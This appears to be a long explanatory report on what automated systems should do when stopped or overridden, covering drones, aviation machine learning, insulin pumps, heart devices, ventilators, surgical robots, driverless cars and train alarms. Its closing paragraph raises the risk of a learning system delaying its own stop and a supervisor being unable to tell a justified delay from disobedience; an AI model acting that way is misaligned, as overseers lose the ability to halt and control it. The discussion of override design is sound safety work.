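No fixed order of responses suits every flight. Suppose a drone that flies at 10 metres per second loses its link 2 kilometres from home with 300 seconds of battery left. In still air it gets back in 200 seconds. Against a wind of 5 metres per second it needs 400 seconds, which is more than the battery allows, so it should land somewhere closer while it can still choose the place.

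Landing straight down is a poor choice above a busy road or a crowd, where it may be better to continue briefly to open ground. If a helicopter is nearby, the climb at the start of a return could be the most dangerous part of the procedure, and descending would be safer. The operator can plan for some of this before take-off by choosing the return height and alternative landing places, but a drone that can't detect people or traffic can't adjust the plan when they appear unexpectedly.

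Height matters most for a parachute, which needs some distance to open and then lets the drone drift with the wind. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from 100 metres takes 20 seconds to land. In that time, an 8-metre-per-second wind carries it 160 metres sideways, possibly from an empty field to a playground. Without a parachute, it would land much closer to where its flight was terminated but hit far harder.

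The EU regulates these responses through its drone classes. In the common C1, C2 and C3 classes, a drone that loses its link must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less effect on people and other aircraft, though some classes treat tethered models differently. In classes C5 and C6, which cover riskier operations, the remote pilot must also have a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system, forces the drone down and prevents powered sideways flight. A C5 drone, which may fly in towns over ground that the operator controls, must also reduce the force of the impact, for example with a parachute.

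These requirements let the pilot end the flight without relying on the autopilot. Unlike a return to base, this independent termination brings the drone down more or less where it is. The safety of the stop therefore depends on what is underneath, which is why the operator has to control the ground area.

Part 107, the main US rule for small commercial drones, requires the remote pilot to make sure that losing control of the drone for any reason won't create an undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property. It doesn't specify how, so a farmer and a film crew can choose different procedures. But this approach depends on each of them planning for a lost control link before take-off, and a default setting that nobody has checked may be wrong for the site.

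### Override and fallback for machine learning

Aviation regulators are still working out how to apply these ideas to machine learning. A 2024 concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and more advanced automation. EASA's roadmap divides the third group by whether a human can override the system's decisions. The detailed specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 cover only the first two groups, so they don't settle when, if ever, an aircraft may carry a learned system that nobody can override.

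Where EASA can't get enough assurance about how a learned component works internally, its concept paper suggests a form of runtime assurance: monitoring the component's output, disabling it when necessary and recovering through a traditional backup. The paper also suggests letting users switch off a function whose wrong outputs would distract them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The difference matters for a stop control because engineers can test in advance what happens when a fixed system disconnects, whereas a changing one might leave the aircraft in conditions they never tested.

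A conventional backup is useful only if it doesn't share the primary system's fault. On Ethiopian 302, a bad sensor corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings and triggered a false stall warning on his side. During the 32 seconds the conventional autopilot was engaged, before MCAS first acted, the bad reading also made the autopilot lower the nose to reach an incorrect minimum speed. If a learned controller on that aircraft had failed because of the sensor, switching to the left autopilot would have given the crew a system affected by the same sensor.

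## What should a medical device do when its automatic control is stopped?

A patient usually still needs treatment after a device's automatic control stops, just as an aircraft still has to land after its autopilot disconnects. With an automated insulin pump or a ventilator, it matters whether someone stops the software from making decisions, stops the treatment or turns off the power.

| What stops | What continues | Main danger |
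|---|---|---|
| Automatic dosing | A preset background dose | The preset dose may not suit the patient's current condition |
| Insulin delivery | Glucose readings and alarms | Dangerously acidic blood, within hours |
| The whole pump | Nothing in the pump | The same, possibly without an alarm |

A pump can also lose power by accident. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled an iPhone app for one of its insulin pumps because the app could crash and relaunch repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery.

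Some of the devices below, such as pacemakers and heart pumps, generally don't use AI. But doctors have long experience stopping them, and stopping an AI-controlled device would raise the same question of what the patient needs next.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm that calculates a dose from the readings, and a pump that delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin through a fine tube called a cannula. In the most common kind, called a "hybrid" system, the wearer still has to enter meals.

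Before this automation, insulin pumps delivered a background dose that the patient and clinician had set in advance, and that dose is now the fallback. Switching a hybrid system to manual mode ends communication between sensor and pump and leaves a standalone pump, according to *Diabetes and technology*, a 2025 review for general physicians. The review recommends the switch for patients who are unwell with ketosis, a build-up of ketones, which are acidic substances the body makes from fat when it lacks insulin. This is probably because the algorithm responds to glucose and receives no ketone measurements.

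However, the preset dose may be out of date. Suppose it is 0.8 units an hour, but the algorithm has been giving 1.2 because the wearer has an infection. Manual mode then delivers a third less insulin, a shortfall of 3.2 units over an eight-hour night. The wearer's glucose will probably rise, but there is time to notice and correct it.

The patient has less time if the insulin stops altogether. Pumps deliver no long-acting insulin, so the body has no reserve once the last dose wears off. Ketones can develop within four to six hours, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* (2023). If they keep rising, they lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes acidic enough to kill.

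*Brain functions and cognition on transient insulin deprivation in type 1 diabetes* (2021) reports a similar time course. Researchers gave fasting participants with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 28, intravenous insulin for three hours and then stopped it. After an average of 5.4 hours without insulin, their glucose had risen from about 7.7 to 14.4 mmol/L, three times the level in participants without diabetes, and their ketones had risen significantly. Intravenous insulin wears off faster than insulin given under the skin, so a pump wearer might have a little longer, though someone who is ill might have less. In both cases, a pump that fails at bedtime can cause serious trouble by morning.

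*Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, advises pump users to keep a supply of the insulin pens they used before they had a pump. Manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours, but that is far too slow to prevent ketoacidosis, so users need the pens in the meantime.

Hospital staff sometimes have good reason to remove a working insulin pump, such as when the patient is unconscious and can't manage it. *Diabetes and technology* advises starting insulin into a vein immediately in such cases. In general, patients who come off a pump should receive another form of insulin within an hour. When they return to the pump, the two supplies should overlap for 60 minutes, because insulin delivered under the skin takes time to start working.

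### When to suspend insulin

Stopping insulin is sometimes the right treatment. Very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness, and more insulin lowers glucose further. Some pumps therefore suspend the background dose automatically if the wearer doesn't respond to a low-glucose alarm. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a 2020 review, the suspension lasts up to two hours, and then the pump resumes its programmed rate.

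Medtronic's MiniMed 640G can suspend insulin before glucose becomes low. It usually does so when the glucose reading is no more than 3.9 mmol/L above a limit the patient has set and the pump predicts that, within 30 minutes, glucose will be no more than 1.1 mmol/L above that limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 3.5 and the wearer is asleep with a reading of 6.0, falling by 1.5 every half hour. The current reading is below 7.4 and the predicted reading, 4.5, is below 4.6, so the pump suspends. At 0.8 units an hour, a full two-hour suspension withholds 1.6 units. The pump has to act early because it can't remove insulin already under the skin.

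*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* (2021) reports 52 predictive suspensions in ten people, lasting 41 minutes on average. None was associated with low glucose, but that is partly because the researchers selected suspensions in which nobody needed extra carbohydrate. The study still suggests that many suspensions can be short.

Automatic restart is sensible for an insulin pump after a low-glucose suspension, because a sleeping wearer may not be able to restart the pump and can't safely go without insulin all night. It would be unacceptable after an emergency stop on a factory machine. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that ketoacidosis is infrequent with low-glucose suspension.

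Now suppose the same person wakes with a glucose level of 16 mmol/L because the cannula is blocked. The algorithm has been directing the pump to deliver more insulin, but little or none has reached the body. Suspending delivery would cut off any insulin still getting through. Switching to manual mode wouldn't help, because the preset dose would have to pass through the same blocked cannula. The wearer needs to test for ketones, inject insulin with a pen and replace the cannula. Pumps have pressure alarms for blockages, but when the background rate is low, the pressure may take hours to build up.

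*Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction*, a 2009 case report, shows that replacing the tube isn't always enough. Doctors admitted a 14-year-old girl with severe ketoacidosis and a glucose level of 816 mg/dL (45 mmol/L). They stopped her pump and gave her intravenous insulin for 42 hours. She then went back on the pump with all new tubing and relapsed. Her doctors attributed the relapse to a pump malfunction, which they detected by testing her blood for ketones. If they had relied on the new tubing and stopped testing, they would probably have found the problem later.

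### One magnet, two opposite effects

Doctors can change how most implanted heart devices work by placing a magnet on the skin over them. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses when the heart beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator detects dangerously fast rhythms and stops them with rapid pulses or a shock, and most can also act as pacemakers.

Surgery is the usual reason for using the magnet. Surgeons often cut tissue with an electric current, and the device can register the electrical noise as a heartbeat. A pacemaker may then withhold its pulses, which can stop the heart of a patient who depends on them. A defibrillator may respond to the same noise with a shock, and the patient may jerk at a critical moment. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found interference in 47 percent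 of operations within 15 centimetres of the device, 7 percent of abdominal or pelvic operations, and none on the lower abdomen or legs.

A magnet placed over a pacemaker usually makes it send pulses at a fixed rate, whatever the heart is doing. A magnet placed over an implanted defibrillator usually turns off its treatment of fast rhythms but leaves its pacing unchanged. Both responses make sense during surgery because they stop the device from acting on false signals. A patient who depends on a pacemaker needs the pulses to continue, while a surgical team can use an external defibrillator if a dangerous rhythm develops.

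A patient who depends on a defibrillator's pacing is at particular risk, because the magnet prevents a false shock but electrical noise can still suppress the pacing. *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails* (Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues, 2025) reports that American guidelines from 2024 therefore call for reprogramming the defibrillator to pace at a fixed rate for these patients. A nurse or surgeon who had learned only that "the magnet makes it pace" could leave such a patient unprotected.

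Some devices don't respond to a magnet in the usual way. At their factory setting, Biotronik pacemakers pace at a fixed rate for only ten beats and then return to normal, so Özkartal and colleagues recommend a 30-second test before surgery. Medtronic's Micra, a pacemaker small enough to sit inside the heart, doesn't respond to a magnet at all, and doctors can program some other devices to ignore one. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* (2022) describes an optional setting on some Boston Scientific defibrillators that keeps treatment off after the magnet is removed.

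Kreimer and colleagues found another exception when they connected 15 defibrillators and eight pacemakers to a heart simulator. They placed a magnet over each device just after ending a session with the external programmer that doctors use to check it. At first the magnet had no effect on any of the seven Biotronik defibrillators, which went on delivering shocks. The delay lasted five minutes in four of them and seven minutes in the other three, and removing the magnet and putting it back made no difference. Two Medtronic pacemakers took a minute and a half to respond, and the other devices responded at once.

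The delay may be meant to prevent accidental deactivation. Kreimer and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it. A surgical team could easily check a defibrillator, apply the magnet and start cutting within five minutes. All seven Biotronik defibrillators showed the delay, but the researchers tested only one or two devices of each type from most manufacturers, so other models may behave differently.

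The Biotronik defibrillators also turned treatment back on after eight hours under the magnet. This protects a patient if somebody forgets to remove the magnet, but it could distress a dying patient whose family and doctors have agreed that the shocks should stop. For these patients, Kreimer and colleagues recommend having a specialist reprogram the device before the eight hours are up.

Some defibrillators confirm the magnet's effect with a sound. Many Boston Scientific models beep for as long as the magnet is in place, so the surgical team knows it has slipped if the beeping stops. Medtronic's tone ends after 10 to 30 seconds, and the magnet can then move without anyone noticing. The continuous beep is better because it confirms that treatment is still off.

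Phones and smart watches with strong magnets can trigger the response by accident. *Magnets in Cell Phones and Smart Watches May Affect Pacemakers*, from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, recommends keeping them at least six inches (15 centimetres) from an implant. The FDA judged the risk low and knew of no injuries at the time.

### A heart pump that might not restart

A person can live for a while with a defibrillator's treatment turned off, but someone whose heart relies on a mechanical pump may not survive even a short stop. In some patients, the HeartWare pump didn't start again after it stopped.

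The HeartWare HVAD is an implanted pump that helps a failing left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. A cable connects the pump to a controller and batteries outside the body. In June 2021 its manufacturer, Medtronic, stopped selling it. According to FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System*, Medtronic had reported more than 100 complaints that the pump was slow to restart or failed to restart, and these problems led to 14 deaths and 13 pump removals. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) groups 106 complaints, received since January 2009, by how the pump was running.

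| Mode | Complaints | Deaths | Urgent removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| Backup | 80 | 10 | 8 |

The motor normally uses two sets of windings, but in backup mode it can run on one if part of the electrical connection to the controller fails. Three-quarters of the complaints involved this mode, which suggests a pump in backup mode is harder to restart. But the figures don't include how often pumps restarted successfully in each mode, so they can't show how much greater the risk was.

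An earlier recall had covered a subset of the pumps. FDA's *Medtronic Recalls HVAD Pump Implant Kits Due to Delayed or Failed Restart* lists 29 complaints, including 19 serious injuries, and two deaths. Medtronic found the cause of the failures in three manufacturing lots but couldn't explain the others, which affected about 0.4 percent of the remaining pumps. Medtronic ended sales both because of the restart problem and because studies had linked the HVAD to more deaths and neurological problems than competing pumps.

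About 4,000 people still had the pump. Medtronic advised against removing working pumps as a precaution, because the surgery might be riskier than leaving them in. Users couldn't suspend use of the device as easily as a hospital can stop using a suspect infusion pump. The company told them never to disconnect both power sources at once, and always to have a spare controller and charged batteries.

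Switching to the spare controller was also risky, because it meant stopping a pump that might not restart. According to FDA's *Recalls Related to the HVAD System*, Medtronic identified another group of pumps with a higher risk of failing to restart in August 2023, and advised patients in the high-risk groups to call their hospital coordinator before changing the controller. From 2022, hospitals could also get a backup controller with modified software for pumps that the standard one couldn't restart. Patients could then make a planned change with help nearby, but a sudden controller failure at home would still be dangerous.

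### Anaesthesia, ventilation and surgical robots

In an operating theatre or intensive care unit, staff can usually respond within seconds, but the patient may deteriorate much faster than someone without insulin. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust treatment using measurements from the patient. Its examples include machines that set an anaesthetic dose based on brain activity and ventilators that set the oxygen supply based on readings from a skin sensor.

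If an infusion of propofol, a common anaesthetic, stops during surgery, the patient may start to wake within minutes. A patient who has also had a muscle relaxant could be awake but unable to move or breathe unaided. If the ventilator stops, the relaxant makes the situation even more urgent, because lack of oxygen can injure the brain within minutes. Staff then have to squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-held bag while someone finds another ventilator.

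A fixed setting is therefore the normal fallback here too. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor comes loose can alert staff and continue treatment at a "pre-determined level".

The most recent setting may be a bad one to keep. Suppose an oxygen sensor slips on a premature baby and reads far too low, and the algorithm raises the oxygen supply from 30 to 60 percent before the device detects the fault. Holding the supply at 60 percent would keep giving the baby too much oxygen, which can damage a premature baby's eyes. It would be better to return to a setting from before the readings went wrong, or to one the doctor had chosen in advance. Air France 447 had a similar problem when its thrust locked at a level too low for steady flight.

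Automation can also hide how ill a patient is. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a device steadily increases the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The pressure stays normal, so no alarm sounds. If the device then reaches its maximum dose and hands over control, the doctor has to treat a patient who has been deteriorating for half an hour. The FDA warns of this effect and recommends showing how much drug the device has delivered over time, as well as the current reading. In this example, the record would have given an early warning by showing the dose rising while blood pressure stayed steady.

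Most surgical robots in use reproduce a surgeon's hand movements and make few decisions of their own, so a halt usually interrupts the surgeon, not an independent AI. But the robot may have instruments inside the patient when it stops. If its arms go limp, an instrument could drop or drag on tissue. Locking the arms keeps the instruments in place, but a patient who coughs or shifts on the table then moves against them.

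It is harder to decide in advance what the grip should do. Jaws that open automatically might release a bleeding vessel, but jaws that stay shut might tear tissue when staff withdraw the arm. A sensible design would stop the movement, hold the arms still and turn off any cutting current, but keep the jaws closed until someone at the table opened them by hand. The surgeon could then withdraw the instruments and finish the operation without the robot. A future robot that sewed by itself would have to stop at a point from which a surgeon could continue, which might rule out stopping halfway through a stitch.

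All of these fallbacks depend on people who can still do the work. The FDA lists skill degradation among the risks of automation, since clinicians who rarely adjust doses themselves or operate without a robot may do it badly when they have to.

### What a fallback has to do

The FDA's nonbinding guidance discusses fallbacks in detail. It defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault", a definition taken from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these controllers.

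That definition leaves out a common reason for stopping. A nurse may turn off automatic control because the patient looks unwell, even though the device has found no fault. The guidance partly covers this elsewhere by recommending that a device give staff the information they need whenever an automatic mode ends. But a manufacturer that designed only for detected faults could meet the definition and still leave the nurse with an abrupt stop. I think a manual stop should lead to the same tested fallback as a detected fault, unless staff choose something else.

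An alarm starts the handover to the user. The FDA recommends that the device report that it has entered a fallback mode, why, what it is doing now and what the user may need to do. If it has been giving a drug, it should also show how much the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. The fallback mode must not interfere when staff take over. Designers should account for users' reaction time, access to the controls and training, then verify that users can do the tasks. A machine with an anaesthetist beside it needs a different design from an insulin pump worn by a child whose parent is asleep down the hall.

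Some safety limits should apply whatever the algorithm orders. The FDA's example is a machine that mixes anaesthetic gas and oxygen, which should never deliver less than 21 percent oxygen, roughly the proportion in air. The FDA also suggests limiting the total dose, including any drug the patient has received that hasn't yet taken effect.

This last point matters most when automatic control restarts. Suppose an insulin pump stops, its wearer injects six units with a pen, and an hour later the wearer fixes the pump. If the pump has no record of the injection and glucose is still high, its algorithm may give another large dose, and both doses will then act together. The FDA therefore recommends that a device prompt the user for details of any treatment given by hand before it resumes automatic control. A device should also log each change of mode so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

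The FDA advises manufacturers to follow IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current consolidated edition of the standard, has clauses on fallback modes, alarms, data logging and managing disturbances such as a sudden change in the patient's response. The committee planned a second edition for after 2024. The US rules on manufacturers' quality systems changed in February 2026 to follow an international standard. However, the FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar overall to the old ones, and the guidance on fallbacks remains available.

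Both documents apply to older control methods as well as to machine learning. The IEC standard explicitly includes neural networks and "fuzzy" controllers, which use graded rules such as "if glucose is rather high, give slightly more". The leading insulin systems mostly use established methods. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G corrects for the size, duration and rate of change of the glucose error, with some fuzzy logic added. Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX use a mathematical model to predict glucose and choose a dose. The control method matters under the EU's AI Act because the Act's stop clause covers only software that counts as AI.

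In its guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on designing machine-learning controllers. It asks manufacturers to discuss them with the agency and to describe the model, how they trained it, and whether the training data represent the intended patients. A fixed fallback dose is useful because it doesn't depend on understanding the model. But if a controller adapts to a patient for months, nobody may think to update the preset dose. A teenager's insulin needs can change a great deal in a year, so the dose that was right when the clinic set up the pump may be badly wrong when the automation stops.

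## How should the effect of a stop command depend on the situation?

A preset insulin dose goes out of date because somebody chose it months before the pump stopped. The designer of a car or train also has to choose its response to a stop command in advance, without knowing where the vehicle will be when the command comes. One remedy is to prepare several responses and have the system select one based on the situation, but that requires a way to compare them.

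### The least harmful way to stop

A system that receives a stop command can still hurt someone before it has stopped, through the stopping manoeuvre, or in the place where it ends up. A reasonable rule is to choose the way of stopping with the smallest total:

*H*(*a*) = *h* × *T*(*a*) + *M*(*a*) + *F*(*a*)

- *a* is one of the available ways of stopping, such as braking in the lane.
- *H*(*a*) is the expected harm, measured here as the chance of a serious injury.
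- *h* is the hazard rate, the chance per second that the system seriously injures someone while it keeps running with its fault.
- *T*(*a*) is the number of seconds until the system reaches its final state.
- *M*(*a*) is the chance that the manoeuvre itself causes a serious injury, for example because the car behind can't brake in time.
- *F*(*a*) is the chance of a serious injury in the final state, before anyone has recovered the system.

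Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are small. The rule also assumes that at least one acceptable way to stop still exists.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a driverless car on a motorway receives a stop command. Stopping in its lane is quick and carries a 0.02 chance of serious harm, counting both the braking and the wait for help. Reaching the shoulder takes 60 seconds, during which the chance of serious harm is *h* per second, and stopping there adds a 0.005 chance. The two options are equally dangerous when 60*h* + 0.005 = 0.02, so the break-even hazard rate is *h* = (0.02 − 0.005)/60 = 0.00025 per second.

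| Hazard rate per second | Stop in the lane | Drive to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.020 | 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.008 |
| 0.00025 | 0.020 | 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.060 + 0.005 = 0.065 |

At the break-even rate, the car would seriously injure someone about once every 67 minutes. That is thousands of times worse than ordinary driving, so with a minor fault, such as a lost GPS signal, the car should drive to the shoulder. If a fault raises the rate to 0.001, driving to the shoulder is about three times as dangerous as stopping in the lane.

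Whether to stop at once depends as much on the road as on the fault. On an empty motorway at four in the morning, the risk of stopping in the lane might be only 0.006. The break-even rate then falls to about 0.000017, so a much milder fault would justify stopping at once.

Often nobody knows how bad the fault is. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that it is trivial, with a hazard rate of 0.00001, and a 5 percent chance that it is severe, with a rate of 0.01. The average is about 0.0005, twice the break-even rate, so the car should stop in its lane even though the fault is probably trivial. The command is also evidence of a fault. If the car's monitors detect no fault but a passenger has pressed the button, the passenger may have smelled smoke, and the car should assume a higher rate than it would from the monitors alone.

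*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how driverless cars prepare for faults and surprises, states the problem differently, as finding the best-performing plan whose chance of becoming unsafe stays below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the car with the mildest fault in the table could drive to the shoulder but couldn't stop in its lane. At the break-even rate, neither option would meet the tolerance, but the car would still have to do something. A tolerance helps designers decide where a car may drive, but after a fault they also need a rule for choosing the least bad option.

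Zheng and colleagues note that even their version of the problem is intractable to solve exactly, because faults and other drivers' choices can combine in too many ways. In practice, designers mostly work out the responses beforehand. The single figure for "serious injury" covers both a broken wrist and a death, so designers also have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

### Passenger alarms on trains

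A train's passenger alarm, for example, applies the brakes at a platform but otherwise lets the driver choose where to stop. The European Union's technical specification for passenger trains (2025) sets out the details.

The direct braking also applies to a train leaving the platform, when somebody may be caught in a door. The driver can cancel the braking only once the train has stopped.

Anywhere else, the driver has 10 seconds (plus or minus one) to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes automatically, though the driver can override the braking at any time. At 160 km/h, a train covers about 440 metres in that time.

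The European specification leaves the choice of stopping place to the driver, so this rule doesn't mention tunnels or bridges. APTA's *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (2024), an American standard with the same pattern, lists tunnels, high embankments, deep cuts and bridges as potentially unsafe places to stop. Each railroad must put its own list into its operating rules and training. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the default is a full service brake, the strongest braking used in normal running. However, a US railroad needs a federal waiver to install such an alarm, because the regulations require a handle that applies the emergency brake directly.

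Under CEN's *Railway applications* (2014), a European standard for these alarms, a train that can't physically detect the platform counts as having left it after about 100 metres or 16 seconds. The automatic braking must use at least two-thirds of the full service brake. If the driver acknowledges the alarm and the train later stops at a platform, the brakes apply when the doors are released, so the train can't leave again with the alarm unresolved. CEN withdrew this edition in May 2022, but the scope of BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system system requirements for mainline rail* keeps the same aims, including that the driver can "keep the train moving" or stop "at a safe location".

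The European Union requires the handle to apply the brakes directly when the alarm system is broken or switched off, so the simple stop is the fallback when the context-sensitive one is unavailable.

Tunnel fires are the best argument for letting a train continue. In 1969 a sleeper train caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The driver kept going, firefighters put out the fire outside the tunnel, and nobody was hurt. In 1972 another night train caught fire in the same tunnel. The driver stopped 5.3 kilometres from one of the exits, within about three minutes of passengers reporting the fire. The crew couldn't put it out and began leading passengers away only after about an hour. The fire injured 714 people and killed 30 through carbon monoxide poisoning.

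The two fires may have differed in more than the drivers' decisions, so tests are a useful check. From 1972, Japanese National Railways burned standing and moving trains in large-scale experiments. *Behavior of a Fire on a Running Train* describes how the railway studied the effects of heat, smoke and gases on neighbouring carriages and the people in them. Takita (1977) surveyed the railway's tests in *Research on Prevention of Train Fire* and concluded that a train on fire in a tunnel should keep going. This supports delaying the stop, but it doesn't explain why European drivers get ten seconds to respond instead of five or thirty.

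A train can't always proceed, though. According to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, Japanese rail companies told drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges, but had no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in a tunnel. JR Hokkaido's manual also required staff to confirm a fire by sight, which delayed the evacuation of a smoke-filled train. A table of responses therefore needs an entry for when the best response is no longer possible.

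Railways can also build better places to stop. After fires in 1996 and 2008, the operator of the Channel Tunnel decided to build two "safe stations" in each of its two running tunnels, according to the trade journal Tunnel. A burning lorry shuttle continues to one of these stations and stops at an exact point, where passengers can leave through an emergency exit into the other tunnel. BBT SE, the company building the Brenner Base Tunnel under the Alps, plans for a train in trouble to leave the tunnel or stop at an emergency station supplied with fresh air. In the formula, these stations reduce both *T* and *F*.

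The rail rule's weakness is that it relies on the driver. On 12 September 2015, a regional train near Heidelberg ran through several scheduled stops in about seven minutes. Passengers pulled emergency brake handles, with no effect, but nobody was hurt. *Störung durch betriebliche Fehlhandlung, 12.09.2015, Hoffenheim* (2021), the report by Germany's rail accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, attributes the incident to a driver who was partly unfit for duty.

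The signallers hadn't noticed anything wrong because the train had passed every signal correctly. When a controller asked about the delay, the driver said that passengers had pulled the emergency brake without good reason, and the controller recorded an outside cause. The ten-second limit protects passengers from a driver who has collapsed, but a confused driver may still be able to press the acknowledgement button. In this case the passengers had better information than the driver, but they had no way to insist on a stop.

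A driverless vehicle also needs someone or something to fill the driver's role. For metros, the urban part of CEN's *Railway applications* allows passengers to be linked to an operations control centre instead of a driver. If a robotaxi company copied this, with automatic braking after ten seconds without a response, every car would stop where it was whenever the company's remote assistants fell behind. The default response would therefore have to be reasonable for a whole fleet.

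### When the stop itself is a hazard

Engineers draw up the table of situations and responses through hazard analysis. They analyze stopping as they would any other function, by identifying how it can fail: the system may stop when it shouldn't, fail to stop when it should, brake too hard, or start moving again by itself. They then consider each failure in every situation the system is likely to encounter.

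Companies usually keep their hazard analyses confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete one. The vehicle is a truck that shields moving roadworks on German motorways. A person drives it to the site, and it then follows the work vehicle along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board. If the system goes outside the limits it was designed for, it switches to a mode called Safe Halt and stops.

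The team used ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. For each failure in each situation, they rated how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings combine to give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous engineering. Failures that rate below A need only ordinary quality control.

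| Situation | Truck switches to Safe Halt by mistake | Truck fails to switch to Safe Halt when it should |
|---|---|---|
| A person is driving it in traffic at up to 90 km/h | B | Not rated |
| It is passing a motorway entry or exit lane | Below A | B |
| It is following the work vehicle on the hard shoulder | No hazard | B |

In traffic, a mistaken Safe Halt would brake the truck at 4 m/s² without warning. The team assumed a driver 35 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, that driver would stop in time, and only someone closer than about 13.5 metres would hit the truck. If the truck also braked at 6 m/s², the driver would need a gap of 37.5 metres, more than the assumed 35. The team gave unintended maximum braking in traffic a higher rating, C.

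On an entry or exit lane, a mistaken stop is much less dangerous because other drivers are already going fairly slowly or ready to brake. The hard shoulder is where a stopped truck should be. Failing to stop is worse in both places, since the truck could drift into the right-hand lane. Safe Halt has a similar hazard, rated B, because the truck doesn't use its sensors to monitor its surroundings in that mode. If it kept rolling, it wouldn't detect that it was entering the lane.

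These findings led to two conflicting safety goals. The truck must never change mode by mistake, and it must always change when it should. A more sensitive trigger helps with the second goal but makes the first harder to meet. Restricting the situations in which the truck can change mode can help with both. For instance, it can switch from manual driving to Safe Halt only when stationary. The team also dropped a plan to have the unmanned truck drive around obstacles in the right-hand lane, because it was too difficult for the project's resources.

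The ratings depend mainly on expert judgement, and the team needed several rounds to agree on them. Stolte and colleagues warn that experts working this way may miss scenarios even for a vehicle that does so little, and a robotaxi encounters far more situations.

As an illustration, a finished table for a robotaxi might look like this. The car would use the first line that applied.

| Situation when the command arrives | Response |
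|---|---|
| The car has just hit something, or someone may be under or beside it | Brake and stay still |
| The steering or main sensors are unreliable | Brake gently in the lane |
| The car is on a level crossing | Drive clear of the tracks, then stop |
| A shoulder or lay-by is less than 30 seconds away | Drive there and stop |
| Anything else, including when the car can't tell | Brake gently in the lane |

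The order of the lines in the table determines what the car does when more than one line applies. For example, if the car has hit a pedestrian on a level crossing, it stays on the tracks. That is right if the pedestrian is under the wheels and no train is coming, but terrible if a train is coming. A designer has to choose the order before knowing which of these will happen, and should be able to defend the choice to an assessor.

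### The argument for one simple action

A stop that always does the same thing is easier to test. If what it does depends on five yes-or-no facts about the situation, testers have 32 combinations to cover, and each further fact doubles that number. They can try one kind of emergency braking at many speeds and on many surfaces, but they can't try every combination of faults, roads and traffic.

A simple stop is also predictable to its user. A single control with several effects can confuse people, as has happened with the magnet that makes a pacemaker pace but leaves a defibrillator's pacing unchanged. A supervisor who doesn't know whether the car will brake or change lanes may hesitate, or may press the button and then do something that conflicts with the car's response.

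But people may not use even a simple control. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. One argument for a gentler stop is that people might be more willing to press the button if they knew it wouldn't throw anyone off their feet.

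The most serious objection is that a context-sensitive stop needs accurate information at a time when something has gone wrong. The earlier motorway example shows how accurate that information has to be. Suppose nine in ten stop commands come with the mildest fault, where driving to the shoulder has a 0.008 chance of serious harm. The tenth comes with a severe fault, where driving to the shoulder would seriously injure someone half the time. Always stopping in the lane has a 0.02 chance of serious harm. A car that always recognised the severe fault, and stopped in the lane only then, would reduce the average to 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0092.

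Each time the car misses a bad fault, the chance of harm rises from 0.02 to 0.5. If it misses a fraction *q* of them, the average chance of harm rises by 0.1 × 0.48 × *q*, or 0.048*q*. This cancels the context-sensitive stop's advantage of 0.0108 when *q* reaches 0.225, so the context-sensitive stop is safer only if the car recognises at least 78 percent of bad faults. A burst tyre may be easy to recognise, but a pedestrian under the car may be very hard to recognise, and Cruise's software failed to do so in San Francisco.

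A simple stop also avoids disputes about whether the car obeyed. If the response depends on the car's assessment of the road, a company can always claim afterwards that continuing was reasonable, and a supervisor can't easily tell a justified delay from a failure to obey. The problem is worse if a learning system decides whether to delay its own stop.

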